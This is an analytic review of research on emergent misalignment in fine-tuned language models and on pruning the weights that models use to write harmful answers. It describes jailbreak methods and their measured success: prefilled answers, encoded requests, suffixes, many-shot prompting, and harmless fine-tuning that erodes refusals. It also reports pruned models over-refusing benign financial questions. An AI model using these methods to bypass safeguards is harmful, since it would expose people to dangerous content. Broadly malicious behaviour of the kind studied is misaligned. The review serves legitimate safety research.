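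The persona selection model is hard to refute because it allows for a range of context-dependent Assistant personas, for new abilities learned after pretraining, and for replies that are out of character. When a language model does something no human speaker would do, such as contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, Marks and colleagues' best guess is that it is simulating the Assistant badly. That may be right, but few observations would then count against the account.

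Li and colleagues tested a more definite claim, that fine-tuning switches the model to a general evil persona. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. The correlation for single prompts would probably be weaker, since they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result.

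They then told four of the original models, without fine-tuning, to act evil. The correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 and averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same four models fine-tuned on insecure code. This is good evidence against a change of character that shows equally on every subject. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, because a question that resembles the training data could bring out the malicious speaker more often. But the persona selection model gave no reason to expect this pattern.

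The form of the training text matters too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the persona features of four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic requests and responses derived from the same content did. The persona account can explain this, because a villainous answer in the Assistant's place reveals much more about the Assistant than a story about a villain does. The result could also be another case of the format effect that Li and colleagues found, because the synthetic pairs look more like the test questions.

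Fine-tuning may do more than change the Assistant's character. If it only gave the Assistant a darker character, the model should still be able to play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent. They conclude that the model's ability to represent characters deteriorates as well. Harmful data doesn't explain all of that deterioration, since GPT-4o chose the extremes in 48 per cent of its answers after training on secure code.

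### Breadth as the cheapest change

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an account by Minegishi and colleagues (2026) that does not rely on personas. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. A training step that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours, and features that occurred together in the pretraining text tend to be neighbours.

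The following illustration, which is invented, reduces the optimisation account to two weights. Weight $a$ affects every subject and weight $b$ affects only medicine:

$$\text{badness on medicine}=3a+b,\qquad \text{badness elsewhere}=3a$$

Both weights start at zero, and training has to bring the badness on medicine to 1. The size of a solution is the sum of the squared weights, $a^2+b^2$. Since $a$ has three times as much effect as $b$, the smallest solution makes $a$ three times as large as $b$, with $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. Its size is $0.09+0.01=0.1$, and it brings the badness elsewhere to 0.9, although the data concerned only medicine. If a rule forbids any change elsewhere, $a$ must stay at 0 and $b$ must rise to 1, which gives a solution of size 1, ten times as large.

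Training can reach the small-weight solution without an explicit penalty on large weights. If both weights start at zero, the gradient for $a$ is always three times the gradient for $b$, so gradient descent moves them along a straight line to 0.3 and 0.1.

The amount of spread depends on how much more effective the shared weight is and on how many specific weights are available. If the shared weight's factor were 1 instead of 3, the badness elsewhere would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if there were nine weights like $b$ instead of one, because each of the nine would need only a small change. This suggests that a model with more freedom to learn the narrow task might spread the badness less.

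The toy model doesn't explain why the shared weight should be so effective, which is its most important omission. It also has separate outputs for medicine and everything else built in, whereas a real model has to recognise which questions are medical. Both of its solutions fit the data perfectly and differ only in how much the weights must change, so if training began at the narrow solution and the rule were removed, the weights would not move.

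### A model that learned only the narrow lesson

Researchers had to produce the narrow solution before they could compare the two in a real model. Soligo and Turner (2025) found this surprisingly difficult in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and when the share was smaller, it learned neither lesson well.

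What worked was to penalise any change in behaviour outside medicine. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one on another subject, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. The training loss was then

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities differ from the original model's, here on the examples from other subjects. It is zero when they are identical, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

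| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

A model can therefore be misaligned only narrowly, and it can give bad medical advice as often as the broadly misaligned one. But the penalty has to be strong. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Those models had learned the general lesson but expressed it too weakly to show up in the test.

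Soligo and Turner compared narrow and general solutions in three forms, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model: a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter, and a single steering vector trained directly. They call a solution efficient if it achieves a low loss on the training data with a small change to the model. To measure efficiency, they scaled each trained solution up and down and recorded the loss at each size. In all three forms, the general solution had the lower loss even when both solutions were at their best sizes, and its best size was typically smaller.

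A solution is stable if its loss rises only slowly when something disturbs it. They replaced each trained vector or matrix $x$ with

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution deteriorated faster in every form. They also removed the KL penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training on the bad medical advice. The models went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

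The conference version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, again reports that the general solution has a lower loss and is more robust, and adds that it is more influential in the pretraining distribution.

Some of this gap follows from the method. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that an extra term in the loss usually makes a model fit its training data less well, so the narrow solution's higher loss is unsurprising. The two measures may also overlap. If $y$ is as long as $x$, as the formula suggests, a larger solution receives more noise, so the narrow solution could look less stable partly because it is larger. Confining a harmless lesson to medicine in the same way would be a useful control. Without that control, it's hard to tell whether misalignment is harder to confine than other lessons.

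The general solution changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one did, on both medical and general questions, although it was typically the smaller change to the model. So the model responds unusually strongly to changes in the direction of the general solution, much as the toy model responds to changes in its shared weight.

The return to the general solution also shows that the toy model is incomplete. Real training moves away from the narrow solution, so the general one must fit the medical data better as well as be more efficient. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others before giving a bad answer, and mistakes in doing so raise the loss sharply.

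Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broadly misaligned model gives each bad token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11 per token. A narrow model does the same for 95 per cent of the tokens but mistakes the rest for non-medical text and gives them a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is 0.33, three times as high. Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions. Someone replied that even slight doubt, such as whether jaw pain is medical or dental, would make the narrow model hedge. The explanation remains a hypothesis, since the post includes no measurements of how the loss varied with how medical a question was.

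As Soligo and Turner acknowledge, none of this explains why models have such an effective general direction. The persona account's answer is that people in the pretraining text who knowingly give dangerous medical advice are seldom trustworthy about everything else, so a model would tend to represent the two faults together. Marks and colleagues also argue that reusing a persona is a simple way to fit later training data, which makes their account partly an optimisation account. The two explanations can both be true unless one denies that the shared part of the model represents a kind of speaker. A July 2026 experiment, described below, compares their predictions for the first step of training.

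### Whether other training runs can find a narrow solution

The KL penalty changes what the model is trained to do. Even without it, a different training path might lead to a solution that fits the data equally well but generalises less broadly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised it again at intervals, which can move a model out of one solution and into another.

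They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other, and recorded the largest gap in alignment. This gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the 24 questions from the original research, about 4 points on 200 general questions, and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Because the gap shrank as the number of questions grew, it was probably mostly noise. Runs with lower training loss were generally more misaligned.

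Like Soligo and Turner, Zhang and colleagues found no narrow solution that fits the data as well as the general one. However, Zhang's team used only one model, one dataset and LoRA adapters, and they note that all their runs may have ended in the same solution.

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) proposed that adapters cause misalignment because they leave too little room to learn a specific skill. Cundy and others at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had reasoned that a very small adapter would learn almost nothing, a medium one would strengthen an existing malicious persona, and a large one could learn to write insecure code as a separate skill. Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate adapter sizes (ranks).

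Cundy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Misalignment rose until a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The peak is weak evidence, for reasons that Cundy mostly acknowledges. The misalignment rate was only about 2 per cent, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Models with a lower loss answered in code more often, and the coherence filter tends to remove such answers, so the decline at high ranks may be partly an artefact. Cundy also had to store the model's weights at lower precision for ranks above 192. Some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis gives no reason to expect any.

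Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a larger effect in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, also with insecure code. They trained one model at each rank.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

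The decline in misalignment among prose answers shows that the models weren't just replying in code more often. In a separate comparison with four runs of each kind, models trained with rank-32 adapters gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for fully fine-tuned models. This supports the idea that misalignment spreads less when a model has more room to learn a specific skill, as with the extra specific weights in the toy model.

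But the peak here is at rank 1, far below Cundy's 50. The rank-1 adapter failed to learn the task, as Cundy had expected of very small adapters, only when Drake and Eberstadt lowered the learning rate. They conclude that rank matters partly because it affects how far training goes. The 7-billion and 14-billion-weight versions of the model showed no such pattern, with misalignment at or below about 2 per cent at every rank.

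Limits on how much training can change a model can't be the general cause of emergent misalignment, because bad medical advice made the 32-billion-weight model about equally misaligned with a rank-32 adapter (25.1 per cent) and with full fine-tuning (22.1 per cent). Drake and Eberstadt suggest that emergent misalignment depends on how far the training data is from the test questions in the model's representations. Code is far from questions about boredom or money, so a model with enough freedom can learn to write insecure code without changing how it answers those questions. Medical advice is much closer to them, and the broad solution still seems easier to learn even when training can change every weight.

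## The weights behind harmful answers, found by pruning (April 2026)

Neither explanation of emergent misalignment identifies the individual weights involved. Orgad and colleagues started with a simpler case: they looked for the weights that ordinary chat models, with no harmful fine-tuning, need to answer harmful requests. They published the study in April 2026 as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. A later version adds attacks and controls and drops "unified" from the title.

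Boyi Wei and Peter Henderson, who took part in the 2024 search for the weights behind refusals, also worked on the new study, which adapts that method to harmful answers. If a model writes harmful answers with the same weights it uses for all its other writing, nobody could remove the ability without ruining the model. But if harmful answers depend on a small set of weights that ordinary answers hardly need, removing those weights should stop the harmful answers and leave the rest of the model working.

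### How the method scores and selects weights

The method needs examples of harmful answers, which a safety-trained model normally refuses to write. The team first weakened each model's refusals by pruning, then had it answer requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 512 harmful requests. They used 412 of the resulting examples to score the weights and kept 100 for choosing settings. Each model wrote its own examples, so its weights were scored on text it can produce.

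Each weight $w$ gets an importance score, which is the weight multiplied by its gradient:

$$I(w)=w\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the weight by $-w$, so the loss changes by about $-w\cdot\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w$, or $-I(w)$. If the score $I(w)$ is negative, removing the weight raises the loss, which means the weight supports the harmful answer.

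A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.4 has a score of 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2, so zeroing it raises the loss by about 0.2 and makes the harmful answer about 18 per cent less likely. (Single weights in a real model have far smaller effects.) If the gradient were +0.4, the score would be +0.2, and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues prune only weights with negative scores. When they zeroed weights with strongly positive scores, the models became more harmful, as the formula predicts.

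Wei and colleagues had used the absolute value of the same product, which measures how much a weight matters but not in which direction. The difference grows when scores are averaged over many answers. If a weight scores −0.2 on one harmful answer and +0.2 on another, its average absolute score is 0.2, but its average signed score is zero. A weight that affects the wording of many answers without consistently making them harmful therefore tends to drop out of the signed ranking.

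A second score protects benign abilities. The team took 412 examples from Alpaca, the collection of everyday instructions, after filtering out anything related to safety, and scored every weight on those answers too. This time they did use absolute values, because they wanted to keep any weight with a strong influence on ordinary answers, whatever its direction. They then pruned the set difference:

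$$S(p,q)=S^{\text{harm}}(q)\setminus S^{\text{benign}}(p)$$

The set $S^{\text{harm}}(q)$ contains the $q$ per cent of weights that matter most for producing harmful answers, and $S^{\text{benign}}(p)$ contains the $p$ per cent that matter most for ordinary ones. Pruning removes the weights that are in the first set but not the second, so raising $q$ removes more weights and raising $p$ protects more.

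To choose $p$ and $q$ for each model, the team tried many combinations and measured how harmful the model's answers were on the 100 reserved requests and how accurately it answered TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Among the combinations that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they kept the one with the best TriviaQA accuracy. If none did, they kept the one that reduced harmfulness most without losing more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. The search makes the method more likely to find a separable set if one exists. However, the results on the reserved requests somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the team chose the settings to do well on those requests.

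The scores worked much better on plain text than on text with the special markers that normally surround the user's and the assistant's turns in a chat model's input. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the markers lead the method to pick out weights that process the chat format.

According to published figures, the final sets contain 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 224 weight matrices in its blocks, so the average is about 180 to 360 weights per matrix. Many of these matrices hold 16.8 million weights or more. In a February talk, Orgad (2026) gave a rougher figure of 100 or fewer for a typical matrix.

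The settings for Llama suggest that the subtraction removes most of the candidate weights. The team's value of $q$ corresponds to 0.004 per cent of the weights, or about 320,000 candidates. If 80,000 or fewer remained after the subtraction, at least three quarters of the weights that most support harmful answers were also among the 0.07 per cent that matter most for ordinary ones. Hardly any would have been by chance. On this reading, harmful answers mostly rely on the same important weights as any other answer, and the method isolates the few weights they don't share. Wei and colleagues had found the same for refusals.

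### How far harmful answers fell

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues had built for their fine-tuning attacks. The requests cover adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. The StrongREJECT classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on how far the model complied and how specific and usable the answer was. A rambling answer scores low even if it contains no refusal, unlike in the 2024 experiments on refusals.

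The unpruned models refuse most of these requests, so the team had to use jailbreaks to test whether pruning had removed the ability to answer. In one attack, they supplied the opening of a compliant answer. Under this attack, pruning lowered Llama's average score from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.17 to 0.00. Orgad explained in the talk that a pruned model often goes back to refusing after the supplied opening, so a lower score could mean that pruning had strengthened refusals without removing the ability to write harmful answers.

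For a stricter test, the team also removed the weights behind refusals. The table shows the results of combining the two attacks. The reductions are for the 100 reserved AdvBench requests, with the best settings that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 5 or 10 percentage points. The last column shows the harmfulness that remained on HEx-PHI with the settings the team chose for its main experiments.

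| Model | AdvBench score before pruning | Reduction, up to 5 points of accuracy lost | Reduction, up to 10 points lost | HEx-PHI score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% | 0.46 |

The reductions of over 90 per cent are impressive, but the HEx-PHI results are much weaker. Llama scored 0.67 on HEx-PHI before pruning, so its harmfulness fell by only about half. The largest model scored 0.46 after pruning, so it still gave a good deal of usable harmful content. The gap may come partly from the settings, which differ between the columns, and partly from the requests, since the team selected the weights using answers to AdvBench. Either way, "substantially impaired" describes the pruned models better than "unable to write harmful answers".

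Pruning slightly reduced the models' benign abilities. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68 to 64 per cent in Llama and from 69 to 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 63 to 58 per cent in Llama and from 66 to 62 per cent in Qwen. Both models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Their answers to trivia questions were about as coherent as before, so pruning had not broken the models generally.

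On harmful requests, by contrast, the pruned models often broke down. When given a request for help with identity theft under the combined attack, the original Llama produced a structured guide, while the pruned one produced text about a "not safe, legal, and healthy topic". Elsewhere it repeated garbled refusals in a loop. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a single letter. According to Orgad, the 14-billion-weight model produced gibberish on harmful requests but stayed coherent on everything else, and the 32-billion-weight model kept more of its coherence, which partly explains its higher score.

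The pruned models get low scores because they lose the ability to continue a certain kind of text. They are not choosing safer content, and they have not simply forgotten a few dangerous facts. In answer to a listener's question, Orgad suggested that the removed weights form a bottleneck through which information has to flow when the model generates a harmful answer. That is consistent with the breakdowns, but the pruning results alone don't establish it, since damage at many separate points could produce the same gibberish.

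### Other attacks and the weakest result

If pruning impairs the model's ability to write harmful answers, it should help against any attack that doesn't change the weights, however the attack gets past the refusals. The later version of the study therefore tests five more classes of attack. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after pruning. A dash means that the attack did not work on the original model.

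| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded requests | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with a jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

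Pruning reduced the score in every case, often to almost nothing. But several of these attacks were weak even before pruning. For instance, encoded requests drew an answer scoring above 0.3 from the original Qwen2.5-14B only about a fifth of the time. These attacks are therefore an easier test for a pruned model than the combined attack.

Pruning worked least well on Llama with many examples in the prompt. At 256 examples, it reduced Llama's score only from 0.425 to 0.239, while it reduced both Qwen models' scores by more than 90 per cent. The protection wore off as the number of examples rose to 16. With up to four examples, the pruned Llama scored at most 0.004. With eight, it scored 0.078, compared with 0.136 for the original model. With 16, it scored 0.245, slightly above the original's 0.218, but the difference is within the noise. After that, the pruned model's score levelled off while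 the original's kept rising, so the gap opened again.

Llama evidently has some way of producing harmful answers that doesn't depend on the pruned weights, and a long run of examples can trigger it. The scores aren't enough to identify it. The pruned model may copy patterns from the examples, or other weights may compensate for the pruned ones, as backup components do in other lesion experiments. In this model, at least, the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers only under some conditions.

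Another limit appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on Dolly, one of the harmless datasets that had weakened refusals in 2023. After the same fine-tuning, the pruned 32-billion-weight model was still about two thirds as harmful as the original. Training can give zeroed weights new values or work around them, much as fine-tuning bypassed the frozen refusal weights in Wei and colleagues' experiment. These results show why Orgad doesn't present the method as a defence or as a way of making a model forget.

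### Whether different kinds of harm share weights

The team selected weights using one kind of harm and tested the pruned model on another, to find out whether the method had identified a set of weights that supports harmful answers in general or separate sets for malware, hate speech and so on. A general set would be the more interesting finding.

Kinds of harm can overlap. A request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy, so pruning the weights selected with it might reduce privacy violations even if the two kinds of harm share no weights. The team therefore removed such requests from the pruning data and checked by hand that none remained in the test. This left enough examples for only some pairs of categories.

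In all three models, pruning for any one kind of harm substantially reduced all the others that the team could test. Pruning Llama with malware examples, for instance, also reduced its adult content, hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad called the strength of this transfer surprising, because interventions on a model's internals rarely generalise so well. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-14B, but that model also turned to gibberish, and gibberish on every harmful subject would look the same as perfect transfer.

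The sets of weights overlap as well. Orgad and colleagues compared them layer by layer with the Jaccard index. Weights for different harmful categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with weights selected for answering trivia questions, where the overlap was close to zero. Chance can't account for the overlap between harmful categories, because two random sets that each covered 0.001 per cent of a model would share about one in 100,000 of their weights.

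It is less certain that the overlapping weights have harmfulness in common. The harmful examples are mostly long answers, many of them instructions, while the trivia answers are short, so some of the difference in overlap could come from the form of the text. The method reduces this problem by excluding the weights that matter most for Alpaca, which also contains many instructions. A comparison with weights selected for a harmless kind of long answer would be a better test than the comparison with trivia.

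Every example in the pruning data answers a request that the model would normally refuse, so the shared weights might instead support answers on subjects where the model has learned to refuse, whether or not a particular answer is harmful. Malware and hate speech would share weights under this explanation too, so transfer between kinds of harm can't distinguish it from a general mechanism for harmfulness. Tests with harmless questions on the edge of a forbidden subject can distinguish the two.

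### What happened to benign financial questions

Standard tests of ability contain few questions of that sort, so the team wrote their own on financial advice. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as requests for insider-trading strategies, but most questions about money are benign. The team hand-picked suitable examples from HEx-PHI's financial category and used them as seeds to generate benign questions.

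| Model | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0.0% → 73.0% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0.0% → 45.9% | 0.0% → 0.5% |

After pruning, Llama refused 70.1 per cent of the questions asking for financial advice, up from 2.3 per cent. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered. The pruned models' TriviaQA accuracy had dropped by only a few points, so a developer who relied on the usual benchmarks would have missed these changes.

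Orgad and colleagues conclude that the pruned weights are closely tied to content that the models have learned to refuse. This seems right, and it also weakens the claim that the weights are specific to harm. Llama needed the same weights to give benign financial answers, or at least to avoid refusing. The phrase "harmful-response weights" still fairly describes how the method selects them.

The team chose financial advice because they expected it to be sensitive, so the damage on other neighbouring subjects may be smaller. Computer security would also be worth checking, since much of the work involves discussing attacks. When a listener at the February talk asked whether removing the malware weights damaged ordinary programming, Orgad had not yet tested it.

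### Three controls

The simplest control is the random lesion described earlier, which changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. The team drew the random set three times, each time matching the number of weights removed from each matrix and the distribution of their sizes. Matching for size matters because the importance score multiplies by the weight and so tends to favour large ones. Without it, the control could not rule out that the method had merely found large weights, whose removal would disturb the model whatever their function.

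In a stricter control, the team left in place the top-ranked weights it had selected and pruned a similar number of the next-ranked weights, which also scored high for supporting harmful answers. This reduced harmfulness, but consistently by less than pruning the selected weights.

The gap between the two groups was small when the team only supplied the start of an answer, and much larger when they had also removed the refusals. It was wider in the Qwen models than in Llama. In Llama, removing the next group was only a little less effective, and it harmed the model's ability to follow instructions more. In the Qwen models, removing it harmed general ability less but left far more of the harmful behaviour.

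The ranking therefore helps show which weights matter most, but it doesn't reveal a natural boundary. If the top group were a self-contained part of the model, removing the next group should have done very little. Instead, it had a weaker effect of the same kind. The figure of 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent depends on where the team chose to cut, so it is better read as the share of weights that was enough to remove for a strong effect than as the size of a mechanism.

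The third control tests whether the method can separate any ability from the rest of a model. If it could, its success with harmful answers would not show anything special about harm. Orgad and colleagues used the same method to try to prune the ability to recall facts, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions and the models' answers. They kept the same protection for ordinary answers and tried many settings of $p$ and $q$.

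The method doesn't cleanly separate every ability. Pruning for factual recall also reduced all three models' ability to write harmful answers, roughly in proportion to their loss of accuracy on trivia questions. By contrast, pruning for harmful answers could remove much of the harmful content before accuracy suffered.

The result is useful, but one of the two abilities depends on the other. A harmful answer needs facts to score well on StrongREJECT, which rewards specific information, whereas a trivia answer does not require the ability to write harmful instructions. Damaging factual recall should therefore reduce harmful answers, but damaging the ability to give harmful answers need not reduce factual recall, even if the weights for both were organised in the same way. Factual recall is also unusually general, so a better comparison would be a harmless ability that is equally narrow, such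 as writing recipes or giving legal advice. If the method could remove those abilities just as cleanly, harmful answers would be one of many kinds of output that can be removed separately.

Orgad and colleagues say that other abilities might be just as separable, and that the control shows only that separability isn't automatic. The experiment supports this modest conclusion.

### Necessity, model size and the choice of coordinates

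Even where the selected weights are necessary for harmful answers, they are very unlikely to be sufficient, because 80,000 weights could not plausibly hold the knowledge of chemistry and programming that such answers draw on. Most of that knowledge must be elsewhere in the model, so deleting the selected weights would leave most of it in place.

The main experiments cover three models with at most 32 billion weights, all of an older kind that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. Orgad agreed in the talk that reasoning models were an interesting open question. Many newer models also use a mixture-of-experts design, and Qi, Wu and colleagues found that safety-critical weights lie in different places in such models. The weights behind harmful responses might also be distributed differently in them.

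Orgad and colleagues also compared four Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes, this time supplying only the start of the answer. Harmful answers were easier to separate from general ability in the larger models. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, they could not reduce harmful answers without a matching loss of general ability. In the 7-billion-weight model they could, but the loss was still significant. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models gave the best results. If the trend continues, separation should be easier in still larger models, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only four sizes of one model family, and the two largest differed little from each other.

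Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. A listener at the talk pointed out that differences between Llama and Qwen in some related experiments could come from how each company's training organised the weights or from inconsistency in the method. The listener suggested that testing whole families would help to decide, and Orgad agreed. The published study warns against reading much into how far harmfulness fell in one model compared with another, since better settings may exist for any of them.

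A listener raised a more basic objection in the talk's chat, asking whether the method assumes that the harmful weights are "axis-aligned" and whether a change of basis would alter the results. Orgad did not address the question in the talk. Bau Lab, the interpretability group at Northeastern University that hosted the talk, published the chat log.

A basis is a choice of coordinates. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix links the $j$th number of the input to the $i$th number of the output, so what counts as a single weight depends on which coordinates those numbers describe. Imagine a tiny matrix that does one job, passing the first input number to the first output. If both sets of coordinates turn by 45 degrees, the same job looks like this:

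$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the job completely requires zeroing one weight on the left and four on the right. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a job that occupied a single weight could occupy as many as 16.8 million in other coordinates.

This matters because much of a language model permits such a change. A programmer could rotate the lists of numbers that pass between the blocks, adjust every matrix that reads or writes them, and get a model with different weights that gives the same answers. Pruning it by the same method would remove different connections. Rotating the intermediate numbers inside an MLP would change the answers, because a fixed function acts on each of those numbers separately. In an MLP matrix, the coordinates for the intermediate numbers are therefore meaningful, while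 those for the lists passed between blocks are largely a matter of convention.

In the talk, Orgad defended a related choice, setting weights to zero. Multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 had shown nothing interesting. Orgad also argued that zero is an arbitrary value in many experiments on activations, whereas zeroing a weight cuts a connection and stops information from flowing through it. This is why zero is the natural value once the connections are given, but the same operation in rotated coordinates would cut different connections.

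The objection applies to the claim about size, not to the causal result. Zeroing these weights in these models reduced harmful answers much more than zeroing random ones did. But the figure of 0.0005 per cent of the weights depends both on how compact the ability is and on how well it happens to line up with the model's coordinates. The success of the pruning suggests that it lines up reasonably well, though another set of coordinates might isolate harmful answers with a smaller change and less damage to subjects such as financial advice.

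Wei and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2024 by repeating their analysis of refusals with ranks. Their method derives each rank's direction from the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. If removing a few ranks also stopped harmful answers, the claim that the ability is compact would no longer rest on counting single weights.

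## How safety training concentrates these weights, and what removing them leaves intact

The weights behind harmful answers are separable from the rest of the model, however one counts them. Either pretraining or safety training might have made them so. Orgad and colleagues compared models from before and after safety training to find out which.

### Reading a separability curve

For each model, the team pruned at many settings of $p$ and $q$ and plotted the results, with the harmfulness of each pruned model's answers under attack on the horizontal axis and its TriviaQA accuracy on the vertical axis. If harmful answers and factual recall depend on the same weights, heavier pruning lowers both together, and the points fall along a roughly straight line. If harmful answers have critical weights that factual recall doesn't need, harmfulness drops before accuracy does, and the curve bends towards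 the upper left corner.

To reduce a curve to one number, the team fixed a budget $b$ for the accuracy that pruning may cost and took the largest fall in harmfulness within it:

$$R(b)=\max_{U_0-U(p,q)\,\le\, b}\;\frac{H_0-H(p,q)}{H_0}$$

$H_0$ and $U_0$ are the harmfulness and accuracy of the unpruned model, and $H(p,q)$ and $U(p,q)$ are those of the pruned model. In an invented example, three settings of $p$ and $q$ reduce harmfulness by 40, 80 and 95 per cent and lower accuracy by 1, 4 and 12 points. If accuracy may fall by at most 5 points, the largest reduction in harmfulness is 80 per cent. If it may fall by up to 20 points, the largest reduction is 95 per cent.

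Since the test requests came from AdvBench, like the examples used to select the weights, a poor result can't be blamed on unfamiliar requests.

### Before and after safety training

The table shows the results when the team supplied the start of a compliant answer and allowed accuracy to fall by at most 5 percentage points (0.05 on the study's scale). The last column counts both outright refusals and warnings, such as a remark that the request is illegal.

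| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction | Refusals and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 0.66 | 47.5% | 19% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 92.2% | 35% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 0.55 | 18.3% | 23% → 13% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | 65.5% | 40% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 0.59 | 93.5% | 48% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.17 | 96.3% | 87% → 99% |
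| Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained | 0.59 | 93.4% | 40% → 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.21 | 94.0% | 87% → 88% |

In Llama, the reduction nearly doubles from the pretrained model to the chat model. Orgad and colleagues call this change mechanistic compression, meaning that harmful answers come to depend on fewer weights, which are easier to separate from the rest. The curves directly support only the claim about separation, because they show how cleanly pruning can remove harmful answers, not how many weights it takes.

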